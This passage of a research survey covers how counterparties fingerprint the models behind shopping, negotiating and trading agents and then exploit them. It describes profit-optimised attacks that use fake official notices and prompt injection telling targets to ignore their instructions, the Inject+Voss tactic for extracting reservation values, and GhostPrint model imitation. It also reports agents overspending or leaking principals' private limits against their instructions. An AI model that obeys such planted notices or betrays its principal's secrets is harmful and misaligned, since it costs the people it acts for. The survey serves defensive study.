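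Yan and colleagues also tested CAPTA on working agents. They ran seven models in each of four agent products (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness) and had all 28 combinations fetch a weather report from a service that used CAPTA. Accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers, which fit into one visit, and 99.7% with 30 answers from three visits. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1% with ten answers and 96.5% with 30. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have shifted the model's preferences.

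None of the agents refused to answer. They didn't ask their users for permission either, because the weather service came as a skill, an add-on with instructions to expect a verification step. An agent that reaches a service directly may need its user's approval. The whole preparation cost an estimated $485, and adding a new model costs at most about $17, so even a medium-sized retailer could afford it.

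### Clicks and timing

A website can also identify a model by recording its actions, without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up answers on Wikipedia and fill shopping carts on Amazon, with 1,050 tasks per model. They added a script to the pages, as a site owner could, that logged every click, scroll, keypress and page change with its time in milliseconds.

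Software then reduced each visit to 41 numbers, including the delay before the first action, the average gap between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and the share of clicks that landed on links. A classifier trained on visits by known models learned which combinations of numbers go with which model. Most of the information that identified a model came from timing. A model's general ability had no clear relation to how easily the classifier recognised it.

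Lugoloobi and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is how often the classifier is right when it names a given model. Recall is how many of that model's visits it catches. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. A classifier cannot get a high score by naming one model at every visit, which ruins precision, or by naming it only in the most obvious cases, which ruins recall.

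The paper's headline figure of up to 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one set of Wikipedia tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, while guessing would give about 0.07. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.4 scored just under 0.70 and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0.66 and 0.75. Identification also improves as the site logs more of the agent's activity. The average was 0.27 after ten logged events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so an agent that buys one item quickly may leave before the site can reliably identify its model.

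All these visits used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six of the models in Browser Use, a harness that also gives the model the page's text. Classifiers trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, close to the 0.17 or so expected from guessing. Training on visits from both harnesses brought the scores on each back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. Classifiers also scored poorly on a website they weren't trained on. One trained on Wikipedia visits scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon visits scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

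The classifier therefore learns how a model behaves in a particular harness on a particular site. A shop can collect its own training data by running known models in the common harnesses on its own pages. Data collection for the study took about three days and $2,890 in fees to model providers, and retraining the classifier takes seconds. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) examines how to distinguish seven browsing agent products by their browser features and behaviour. Because knowing the harness helps, a site could identify the product first, then apply a classifier trained for it. A shop cannot produce training data for a harness that a company has built itself and keeps private.

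### How an agent uses its tools

Wang and colleagues identify models by how they work through programming tasks. Their method, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small jobs, each in two versions. In one job, the tests run normally in the first version but fail once with a temporary error in the second. LIDAR records whether the agent tries again, looks for the cause or starts changing code. The other jobs show whether the agent checks its work without being told to, and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions.

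LIDAR picked the right model out of 24 in 91.4% to 98.9% of cases when it had separate reference data for each of three harnesses. The 24 included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A seller could rarely use this method, because it relies on records from the computer running the agent, and an outside service receives only the requests sent to it.

LIDAR's success suggests that a model's habits show in any long enough series of decisions, including a negotiation. A published bargaining profile might serve as the reference fingerprint. Liang and Xu reported Gemini 3 Pro's typical opening claims, and *TERMS-Bench* gives typical offers round by round. A seller could run the likelihood calculation on the buyer's offers instead of on answers about animals. None of the fingerprinting papers tried this, and it would probably be less reliable than CAPTA because a deployer's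 instructions can greatly change a model's offers.

### Models missing from the observer's list

The accuracy figures above all assume that the observer has reference data for the agent's model. If the observer has never tested that model, a simple classifier will name the nearest match, and the observer will apply the wrong profile. Observers therefore need a way to recognise unfamiliar models.

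Browser traces are a poor way to detect a model that the classifier wasn't trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier could separate its visits from those of known models. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random visit by the unknown model looks less familiar to the classifier than a random visit by a known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84. But Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, which means its visits tended to look more familiar than those of known models.

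CAPTA does better than LIDAR, though it needs all 30 questions. In a test with 20 known models and five unknown ones, Yan and colleagues set the threshold to mistakenly reject about 5% of known models. CAPTA then rejected 89.9% of the unknown models and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. When they allowed 10% of known models to be mistakenly rejected, CAPTA rejected 94.5% of the unknown models but correctly identified only 89.8% of the known ones. In a comparable test, LIDAR rejected 85% to 88% of unknown models and correctly identified 71% to 76% of known ones.

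An agent may also use different models for different steps, for instance a cheap one for browsing and a stronger one for the final decision. Wang and colleagues assumed a single model per agent and left mixed agents to future work. A seller therefore risks identifying the model used for browsing and applying its profile to the one used to decide on the price.

A seller can also identify the model but find no published profile of it. CAPTA covers GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, while the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the bargaining papers are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The browser study is a closer match to the published profiles, because it covers GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also the newest models in Affonso's cooperation profiles.

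### Hiding the model

Telling a model not to reveal its name does little against identification methods based on behaviour. When Wang and colleagues gave six models such an instruction, LIDAR still identified all of them correctly in one harness, and its accuracy in another fell only from 97.2% to 91.7%.

Because timing reveals so much, Lugoloobi and colleagues tried inserting random pauses between an agent's actions. The pauses sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary visits. After retraining on visits with pauses, the classifier recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links.

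As a defence, four models were also told to follow a fixed shopping routine: begin with one short search, inspect the results in order and avoid going back. This cut the classifier's F1 from 0.917 to 0.443. After training on visits that followed the routine, the classifier scored 0.955, higher than before the defence.

These defences last only until the observer collects new examples. A deployer can make collecting them harder by keeping its instructions private and changing them often. A private harness should help against browser traces for the same reason. It would probably help less against CAPTA, because Yan and colleagues used the same reference data for all four agent products and still reached 99.7%.

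An agent could also refuse CAPTA's questions, or its deployer could have ordinary software pick the answers at random. Yan and colleagues expect some users to try these evasions as the method becomes better known. They suggest mixing in real CAPTCHA puzzles, so that an agent cannot skip the test, and using images or audio to make the preference questions harder to spot. They did not test the evasions or the countermeasures.

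A more ambitious defence is to imitate another model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) introduces a technique for this called GhostPrint, although with dishonest providers in mind. GhostPrint trains a weak model on a stronger model's replies to the kinds of questions used in fingerprinting tests. It then trains the weak model further on those of its own replies that score as most convincing on a copy of the test. The weak model cannot match the stronger one on everything, but it only has to match it on the questions the observer is likely to ask.

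When the weak model imitated a larger one from the same family, LLMmap accepted the imitation in 76% to 95% of tests. It almost never accepted imitations of a model from another family, with acceptance rates of 0% and 6%. But a detector trained on ordinary chat replies accepted more than 95% of the imitations across families, and a statistical comparison called Model Equality Testing accepted 23% to 60% of those within a family. The experiments used small, older models with at most 14 billion parameters.

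If a buyer's agent could imitate another model convincingly, the seller would prepare for the wrong opponent. But GhostPrint, a method for such imitation, requires access to the imitating model's weights, so most firms that build agents on Claude or GPT models can't use it. Zhang, Li and Wang also did not test it against CAPTA or browser traces.

### Checking that a provider serves the model it sells

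Much of this research is meant to protect customers. Many of them reach a model through a reseller or a hosting company and cannot directly check which model answers their requests. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, an older version or a heavily compressed copy. Bruckner cites an audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not match those from the developer's original weights.

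A customer can run such an audit with Bruckner's one-word questions. The customer first records the model's answers from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service, then asks the provider the same questions and measures the distance between the two patterns of answers. About 240 queries, costing a few cents at most, are enough for an error rate of 9.5%.

In Bruckner's survey, the distance between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an openly available Qwen model was 0.141, almost exactly the typical distance between two samples of the same model. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten of those pairs, the two providers' versions differed more than some pairs of different models do.

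Bruckner treats these as statistical anomalies, not evidence of fraud, since updated weights, approved compression or caching could explain them. Even the full set of questions has a 7.3% error rate, so it would wrongly flag about one honest provider in 14. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the provider for an explanation. GhostPrint shows that a determined cheat can train a model to pass, so passing is not conclusive either. LIDAR offers a similar check to developers who rent the model behind a coding agent. It uses the agent's actions on the developer's own machine, so a provider cannot defeat it just by rewording the replies.

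A firm that chose its purchasing agent from a leaderboard may be getting a substitute for the model it read about. A seller that relied on the advertised name would then use the wrong profile, but it could discover the actual model by fingerprinting the agent.

### From a name to a profit

Lugoloobi and colleagues describe what a hostile website could do once it knows which model an agent uses. It could choose a prompt injection that works on that model, serve confusing pages that run up the user's computing bill, or show the agent false content that other visitors never see. They did not carry out any of these attacks, so they tested only the identification part of their claim that agents can be "identified and exploited". Yan and colleagues state that exploitation is outside the scope of their work.

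The attacks discussed in the two papers mostly involve planted instructions and manipulated pages, where knowing the model saves the attacker from trying many versions. Neither paper measured whether a seller that knows the model gets a better price than one that doesn't. Their agents also did simpler tasks than bargaining, such as looking up facts, filling a cart or fetching the weather.

For a counterparty willing to prepare, identifying the model behind an agent in a widely used product is probably no longer the main obstacle. The profile's accuracy then matters more, because identifying the right model does not help if the profile fits the deployed agent badly.

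## How an adversary exploits a negotiating or purchasing agent

An agent is easiest to exploit when it responds to the same moves in the same way every time. A person who overpays once will probably be more careful afterwards, but an agent often starts each deal with the same instructions and no memory of the last one. A counterparty that deals with the agent repeatedly, or rents the same model to practise on, can try different approaches and keep whichever earns the most.

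If a negotiating or purchasing agent's strategy never changes, an adversary only has to search for the strategy with the highest expected profit against it, called the best response. The adversary doesn't need to understand why that strategy works. If both sides adapt, the best response keeps changing as the agent's strategy changes.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compared models' behavior with Nash equilibria in auctions, markets and public-goods games. The models conceded too much and gave way to pressure and to anchoring, where an extreme first offer pulls later offers toward it. An adversary can search for these weaknesses, and a second group of researchers has measured how much an adversary can earn by doing so.

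### Letting profit choose the attack

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Testers often work through a list of known attacks and have a person or another model judge each reply. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, used neither a list nor a judge. They let an attacking agent search for whatever made it the most money from a fixed target:

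1. Give the target model the rules of a game and its own private costs, and tell it to maximise its payoff.
2. Give the attacker similar instructions to start with.
3. Write three variations of each set of attacker instructions.
4. Play several games with each variation and average the attacker's profit.
5. Keep the four most profitable variations and return to step 3, for five rounds in all.
6. Play 20 new games with the winning instructions and 20 with the original ones, and compare the profits.

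GPT-5.2 played the attacker in every test. Only its instructions changed, not its weights. A search of this size tries roughly 50 to 60 sets of instructions. The procedure doesn't reward lying itself, so it would keep a fair offer if that earned the most.

In the bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, so any deal produces a total surplus of 40, and both get zero if they fail to agree. An even split leaves each player with 20, which is about what the attackers earned before the search.

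| Target model | Attacker's mean surplus before the search | Attacker's mean surplus after the search | Target's mean surplus after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

When the two sides agree, their profits add up to 40 units, so an attacker can earn more than 40 only if the target accepts a loss. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with freely downloadable weights, accepted 5 of the 100 units in every game, even though its cost was 30. Refusing would have left it 25 units better off each time.

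GPT-5.2 appears to have done best because its attacker averaged slightly less than 40, but it lost about 20 on average in the games that ended in a deal. The two sides' averages in that row add up to only 26. Each deal produces 40 in total and each failure produces nothing, so the two sides must have agreed in 26/40 of the games, or about 13 of the 20. The attacker earned about 60 on average in those 13 games. The wide confidence interval around the attacker's mean, from 25 to 53, is consistent with GPT-5.2 either refusing outright or giving in almost completely.

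Kimi-K2, by contrast, seems to have agreed in every game but lost only 2.4 on average. A leaderboard based on the attacker's profit would therefore rank GPT-5.2 as the safest of the six models, while one based on the principal's losses would rank Kimi-K2 well ahead of it.

In a trading game with the same values as the earlier example, the attacker was the buyer of an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 80 to the buyer. The attacker's profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 29 to 60, so the average price fell to about 20, half the seller's cost. Against GPT-5.2, the attacker's profit rose from 18 to 37. If every game ended in a deal, GPT-5.2 sold at about 43 and kept 3 of the 40 units of total profit.

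GPT-5.2's exploitability in the trading game was therefore at least 17, compared with an even split of 20. It may be higher, because a longer search might find a more profitable attack. The invented agent that pays 72 has an exploitability of 12.

The search also worked in the two remaining games. In one, two players could jointly fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each. The attacker got GPT-OSS-120B to pay the whole 100. In the other, two bidders each submitted one sealed bid for an item they both valued at 30. The attacker's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 29, so it usually won and paid almost nothing.

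These targets were bare models with short instructions, and no software checked their deals. The results show what deals a model will accept under pressure, and these are worse than the deals a well-built purchasing system would allow.

### What the winning attackers did

Wang and colleagues sorted the attackers' messages into 21 groups. Some contain ordinary haggling, such as opening low, conceding in small steps, or asking the seller for its lowest price, and one contains proposals for an even split. The most damaging messages tended to misrepresent the situation. In the bargaining game, one attacker persuaded its target that the payoffs were reversed, so the smaller share was really the larger one.

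Other attackers posed as an auditor, a compliance office or the organiser of a test. They announced a range of approved prices, or warned that further haggling would lead to a penalty. In the funding game, attackers claimed they could contribute no more than a small fixed amount. In the auction, some attackers proposed that both sides bid low, but they then bid higher themselves.

Wang and colleagues stress that their attackers mostly used negotiation tactics rather than jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, but the distinction is not so clear. Around half of the 21 groups involve a fake official notice, and several of the printed examples tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which is prompt injection. Many of the notices appear to come from benchmark software, which would make little sense in a real sale, but a notice that seemed to come from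 the marketplace or a payment company could have the same effect.

The paper includes examples of winning messages, so it is closer to instructions for an exploit than any of the bargaining and cooperation profiles described earlier. The examples alone don't show how well those messages work against other models.

Fixed tactics are much weaker than optimised ones. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as agents for people seeking refunds, disputing medical bills or selling second-hand goods. A scripted counterparty tried seven tactics in each situation. The share of negotiations in which the agent violated a duty to its principal rose by 16 percentage points when the counterparty planted an instruction in a message, and by 4 points when it asked for private information under a pretext. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no detectable effect.

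Yet false authority and urgency both appear among Wang and colleagues' winning attacks. The two studies tested mostly different models, but their different methods probably explain much of the contrast. Liu used the same templates on every model, while Wang and colleagues searched for wording that worked on a particular target. An agent that passes a test with standard pressure tactics may therefore fail against an adversary that has practised on it.

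### Getting the agent to reveal its limit

An adversary that learns the agent's reservation value can demand that price and wait. In an AI negotiation competition described by MIT Sloan, an entry called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection to trick its opponents into revealing their reservation values.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same project, covers about 120,000 of the negotiations and explains the second half of the strategy. Whenever an opponent proposed something worse than the limit that opponent had revealed, Inject+Voss used a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss and asked how it was supposed to accept that. The entry claimed more value than any other. However, it ranked in the bottom 4% for opponent satisfaction, which the opposing agents reported in a questionnaire, and so it did not win the overall prize.

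Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services to large corporations. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that such techniques may already be influencing commercial systems.

All the agents in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini. The 253 participants supplied only the instructions, so those instructions account for the differences between strong and weak entries. The same model can therefore be the exploiter or the victim, depending on what its deployer has written. The result is limited evidence about newer models, especially since GPT-4o-mini also performed badly in several of the bargaining studies.

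The competition's best-known finding is that warm agents did better than cold ones. One entry, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport first and then used what it had learned to claim as much value as possible. Warmth helped mainly by keeping talks from breaking down. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less value than others and dominant agents claimed more. An adversary can therefore use friendliness to keep the other agent talking, but it needs another tactic to get a good price.

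Liu's benchmark measures how much an agent loses by revealing its limit. When the agent states its reservation value, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that and does not change its offer. A simple program that shared useful evidence, kept its secrets and asked before exceeding its authority obtained 70% of the surplus available to it, but the same program obtained none when it also sent one sentence stating its limit.

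The 17 language models in the benchmark revealed their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Sixteen of them revealed it more often than they accepted a deal worse than that limit. An agent told never to go below 145 may therefore obey, but still mention that number and settle at it.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading commercial models, which Liu did not do. A second model read each of the agent's replies and tried to infer the principal's private facts, which the researchers weighted by how much harm disclosure would do. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% of this information and GPT-5.5 leaked 19%, while the small open model Qwen3-4B leaked 58%. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints.

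Newer models seem to be more discreet, but not reliably. The figures are for a single reply, and a counterparty can ask again. Robinhood customers can choose Opus 4.8 for trading, so the result applies to an agent that handles real money.

### Overspending, settling early and taking the first offer

Some agents lose money even when an adversary does nothing clever. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), nine models bought and sold real products, including phones, cars and houses, with five budgets. The models are now old, but the patterns in their behavior still show what a seller would look for.

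Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Some also paid more than the listed retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer disclosed it, against its instructions. The seller then based its offers on that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

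Buyers with larger budgets also settled sooner. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a high limit makes the agent bargain less hard. Part of the gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a deal within budget if it gets a discount. Even so, a deployer has little reason to tell an agent that it may spend $1,000 on something that usually costs $600.

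Weak models lost much more as sellers than as buyers. When GPT-3.5 sold to the stronger DeepSeek-R1, the average price was 14% lower than when DeepSeek-R1 traded with itself. As a buyer, GPT-3.5 paid only 2% more. A merchant that uses a cheap model to sell may therefore be a better target than a consumer who uses one to buy, although a few very expensive houses strongly influenced these averages.

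Agents that choose between several sellers have a different weakness, a bias toward the first proposal they receive. In the simulated market described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistants accepted the first proposal from competing businesses 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. A seller can exploit this by replying faster than its rivals. It doesn't need a profile or a fingerprint, because every model tested had the same bias.

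### Knowing the limit without profiting from it

Private information doesn't always bring a financial gain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over household goods such as rice and soap. In some trials both sides knew each other's reservation values, and in others only one side knew the other's. In each round, both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

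Another model scored the transcripts for credulity, from 0 for ignoring the other side's claims to 4 for trusting them completely. In the trials where one side was better informed, the uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7, which is somewhat too trusting. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.3 as a buyer and 2.6 as a seller, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 and 2.5. The informed agents exploited this with misleading claims about their own limits.

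The uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the surplus, depending on the model and role, although game theory predicts that the informed side will get more. Because the uninformed agents had no information about the other side's true limit, they opened with a price beyond it in about two thirds of trials, which worked like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agents had enough information to tell that a deal was possible and seemed ready to settle, so they made softer opening offers and conceded more.

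The result was very different when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for profit, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. With one of two training methods, the model sold so aggressively that the average price exceeded the item's value to the buyer. It also became less honest, although nothing in the reward encouraged lying. A version trained as a buyer lost almost all of its price advantage when the researchers removed its messages.

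A counterparty may gain little by pasting a published profile into its own agent's instructions, because ordinary models are poor at exploiting what they know. It should be able to gain much more by optimising its agent for profit, or by writing a program that demands a fixed price and waits. This is an inference, because the experiment gave agents the opponent's exact limit rather than a behavioural profile.

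### Rules learned from recorded attacks

The search that finds attacks also produces a record of how they worked, which can help with defence. Wang and colleagues selected transcripts of the games in which each target model had lost the most. They had the model read these transcripts and summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to the beginning of its instructions, without changing the model itself.

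When the same attacker played the bargaining game against the hardened agent, GPT-OSS-120B's average surplus rose from −25 to +7, the largest improvement. GPT-5.2's rose from −13.1 to +9.3, the highest final average, and MiniMax-M2.5's rose from −17.9 to only +1.6. All six models stopped losing money on average, but each got less than half of the 20 units that an even split would have given it.

A stricter test lets the attacker search again once the defence is in place. A defence that passes a weaker test may block only the messages the target has studied. Defences against fingerprinting have the same problem, since random pauses hid a browsing agent's model only until the classifier was retrained. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the hardened agents held up against re-optimised attackers in most settings, while a minority needed more rounds of attack and defence. They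 give no figures for this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement lasts.

General warnings are less effective. Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of its duties to its principal, but this did not significantly change how often it got the right outcome without violating any of those duties. A longer set of loyalty instructions from another benchmark reduced violations, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. An agent that distrusts everyone is hard to exploit but not very useful, so anyone who hardens an agent should also test it against honest counterparties.

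### Limits enforced outside the model

A more dependable defence is to let the model propose deals while ordinary software decides which ones go through. An attacker who persuades the model that 5 units are worth more than 30 still can't change the result of a program that subtracts the cost from the price. A check that rejects any loss-making deal would have raised GPT-OSS-120B's result in the bargaining game from −25 to at least zero, and would have stopped the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study.

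*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 50 adversarial buyers, some of whom made extremely low offers, fished for private data or tried to change the seller's role. The seller's minimum price was 90 and the buyer's maximum was 120. Without controls, a seller running GPT-5.4-mini reached a deal with no rule violations in only 6 of the 50 negotiations. With software that checked each proposal and corrected the ones it rejected, the seller did so in 48.

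With another model, Qwen-plus, 60% of negotiations led to valid deals when the software only blocked bad proposals, compared with 94% when it also replaced them. But a buyer can exploit these replacements. If the seller's agent proposes a price below the seller's limit of 90, the software changes it to 90, so a buyer that pushes hard enough can end up paying exactly 90 and keeping the entire surplus of 30.

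Developers can also verify rules of this kind far more thoroughly than they can verify a language model. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a pricing agent with a separate rule-checking program, which rejects prices less than 10% above cost and weekly discounts over 40%. Its developers used a model checker, a tool that works through every state a system can reach, to test a set of price and advertising choices over 52 simulated weeks. Every corrected action stayed within the verified limits.

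A cap set at the reservation value prevents losses but still lets the seller take the whole surplus. In the example where the buyer values the item at 80, a cap of 80 would still let the agent pay 72. A deployer can protect more of the surplus by basing the cap on the market price. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) proposes a planner that estimates how likely sellers are to accept each price, then chooses both a cap and the number of sellers to negotiate with at once. The language model writes the messages, and a separate layer checks every action before it takes effect.

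Negotiating with several sellers makes a tight cap less risky. Suppose half of sellers would accept 60. An agent with a cap of 60 has a 50% chance of a deal if it approaches one seller, and an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one deal if it approaches three. This assumes that the sellers decide independently, which would be wrong if one firm ran all three.

### Keeping information private

Software that checks prices does not control what the agent says. A guard that Liu added to block unauthorised actions by Qwen3.5-9B prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but left disclosures unchanged. A deployer could avoid part of the problem by giving the model a target price instead of the true limit and having separate software approve or reject each deal. A counterparty could still discover the limit by lowering its price until a deal went through, so the deployer would also need to restrict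 the number of attempts.

Shi and colleagues also tried filtering messages. They gave a Qwen-plus seller deliberately weak instructions and had it negotiate with adversarial buyers. With fixed rules alone, violations got through in 57% of negotiations. Adding three rules learned from earlier failures reduced this to 31%. These rules covered payment details, promises to disclose information and moving the payment off the platform. When the seller was a Claude model, the same rules cut violations from 53% to 25%. They never blocked a safe action in negotiations with ordinary buyers. Adding rules from all 26 candidate groups, including those that had failed testing, blocked safe actions in 13% of the Qwen-plus seller's negotiations with ordinary buyers.

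Developers can also train a model to be more discreet. Huang and colleagues trained three small open models against an opponent that tried to infer private facts from their replies. They rewarded the models for progress on the task and penalised them for leaks. Leakage fell from 37% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 19% for Qwen3-4B, and both models became slightly better at the task. Against a different opponent that was not used in their training, the two models kept 83% and 87% of the reduction. In most of the remaining leaks, the agent made a legitimate request and then supported it with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

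## Trading agents and public trading records

An adversary who can predict a trading agent's orders can profit without contacting the agent, whereas a seller has to deal with a buyer's agent to profit from its habits. This is possible because orders on an exchange are matched with those of strangers. If the agent is about to make a large purchase, the adversary can buy first and sell at the higher price that the purchase causes. Training an agent to resist pressure and lies helps against optimised attackers in bargaining, but it gives no protection here because the adversary isn't trying to persuade the agent.

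The profit depends on liquidity (how much people can buy or sell without moving the price) and on how other traders respond when they know an order is coming. They may raise the cost of the order by trading ahead of it, or lower that cost by competing to fill the order.

### Predatory trading and sunshine trading

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled a market with a few large traders, one or more of whom run into financial trouble and have to sell. The other large traders know who is in trouble. The price is

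p = μ − λ(S − X)

where μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the total supply and X is the amount that the large traders hold between them. Ordinary investors hold the rest, and λ is how far the price falls for each extra unit they have to absorb. A high λ means an illiquid market.

Suppose λ is $1, the price is $100, and two large traders hold 10 units each. If only the distressed trader sells, the price falls steadily to $90 and the trader receives about $950. If the other trader also sells 10 units at the same time, the price falls to $80 and each receives about $900. The second trader then buys 10 units back for about $850 as the price recovers to $90. This predator ends up with its original holding and an extra $50, the same amount the distressed trader lost.

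Predation is profitable if the market is illiquid and the distressed trader's position is large compared with what other traders can afford to buy. It is most intense when there are few predators. A predator can also cause the distress by pushing the price down until another trader has to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, as one reason others may know that a trader will sell. They consider predation an argument against very strict disclosure rules.

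Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, studied the opposite case, where traders who need to move money and have no special information about the asset announce the size of their orders in advance. Normally, a buyer worries that the seller has heard bad news and offers less to cover that risk. A believable announcement removes this worry and gives people who want to take the other side of the trade time to prepare. Announcing typically lowers the announcer's costs, but its effect on everyone else is ambiguous.

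In *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016) looked for both effects around the trades of a large oil fund. The fund holds futures contracts, so it has to replace expiring contracts with later ones on predictable dates. On those dates, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, more accounts offered to trade, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic predation. They attribute this to the market's resilience, meaning that prices recovered quickly after large trades. The fund's execution costs were still high, averaging three percent a year.

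Secrecy can also do harm. *Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2025) shows that when traders can't see the flow of orders, some supply less liquidity, and a small shortage can grow into a sudden crash.

An agent that buys the same index fund every Friday resembles the oil fund, so publishing its habit should cost its owner little. An agent that sells everything after a 5% loss is closer to the distressed trader, at least in an illiquid market. To exploit that rule, a predator also needs to know how much the agent holds and what it paid, which profiles rarely include but a live trading record can.

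### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 published nearly everything a hostile trader would want to know about six accounts in Alpha Arena, a trading contest between AI models. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest, whose first season ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1 gave identical instructions and $10,000 each to two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1, and four American ones, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

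The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies through an exchange called Hyperliquid. These contracts have no end date and track the price of the underlying coin. Traders can bet that the price will rise (going long) or fall (going short). They can also use leverage to take a position worth many times the money they put in.

Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model the latest prices, some market indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model replied with an action, a short justification and an exit plan that included a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition for abandoning the trade. Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* reported that the rules required a stop-loss on every position, although GPT-5 sometimes failed to set one.

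Visitors to Nof1's website could read the market data and the models' replies, but not the system prompt, which contained the standing instructions. Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid*, a newsletter article from the first days of the contest, noted that the site also listed the 80 most recent trades and that the accounts' wallet addresses were circulating on X. Anyone with an address could check that account's trades on the exchange's public ledger.

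Nof1 describes a trade in which Claude went long on 0.62 Bitcoin at about $108,000 on the morning of 19 October, with 20 times leverage. Claude set a stop at $106,361 and a target of $111,000. It chose to hold in 443 consecutive checks over nearly 16 hours, until the price hit the target and the position closed automatically. Empire put the profit at $1,807. While the position was open, an observer could have known the two prices at which Claude planned to sell.

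Nof1 also published each model's tendencies:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely went short, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much more often.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro traded the most and, in trials before the launch, was the likeliest to abandon its exit plan early.
- Qwen3-Max took the largest positions and set its stops and targets closest to the price at which it entered.

These patterns were consistent across Nof1's early trials, but the models' rankings varied between runs, and small changes to the prompt could alter their behaviour considerably. Some habits may persist across versions and markets. In later Alpha Arena contests, eight models traded US technology stocks. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Claude still mostly went long and that Qwen readily used high leverage (Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

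### Copying the models or trading against them

The simplest way to use a live trading record is to copy the trades. According to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025), people could copy the models' trades automatically through Coinpilot. BingX (2025), a crypto exchange, opened its own contest with the same six models and let customers copy them. Another exchange, BitMEX, lets users copy leading Hyperliquid traders or "reverse copy" them by taking the opposite side of every trade.

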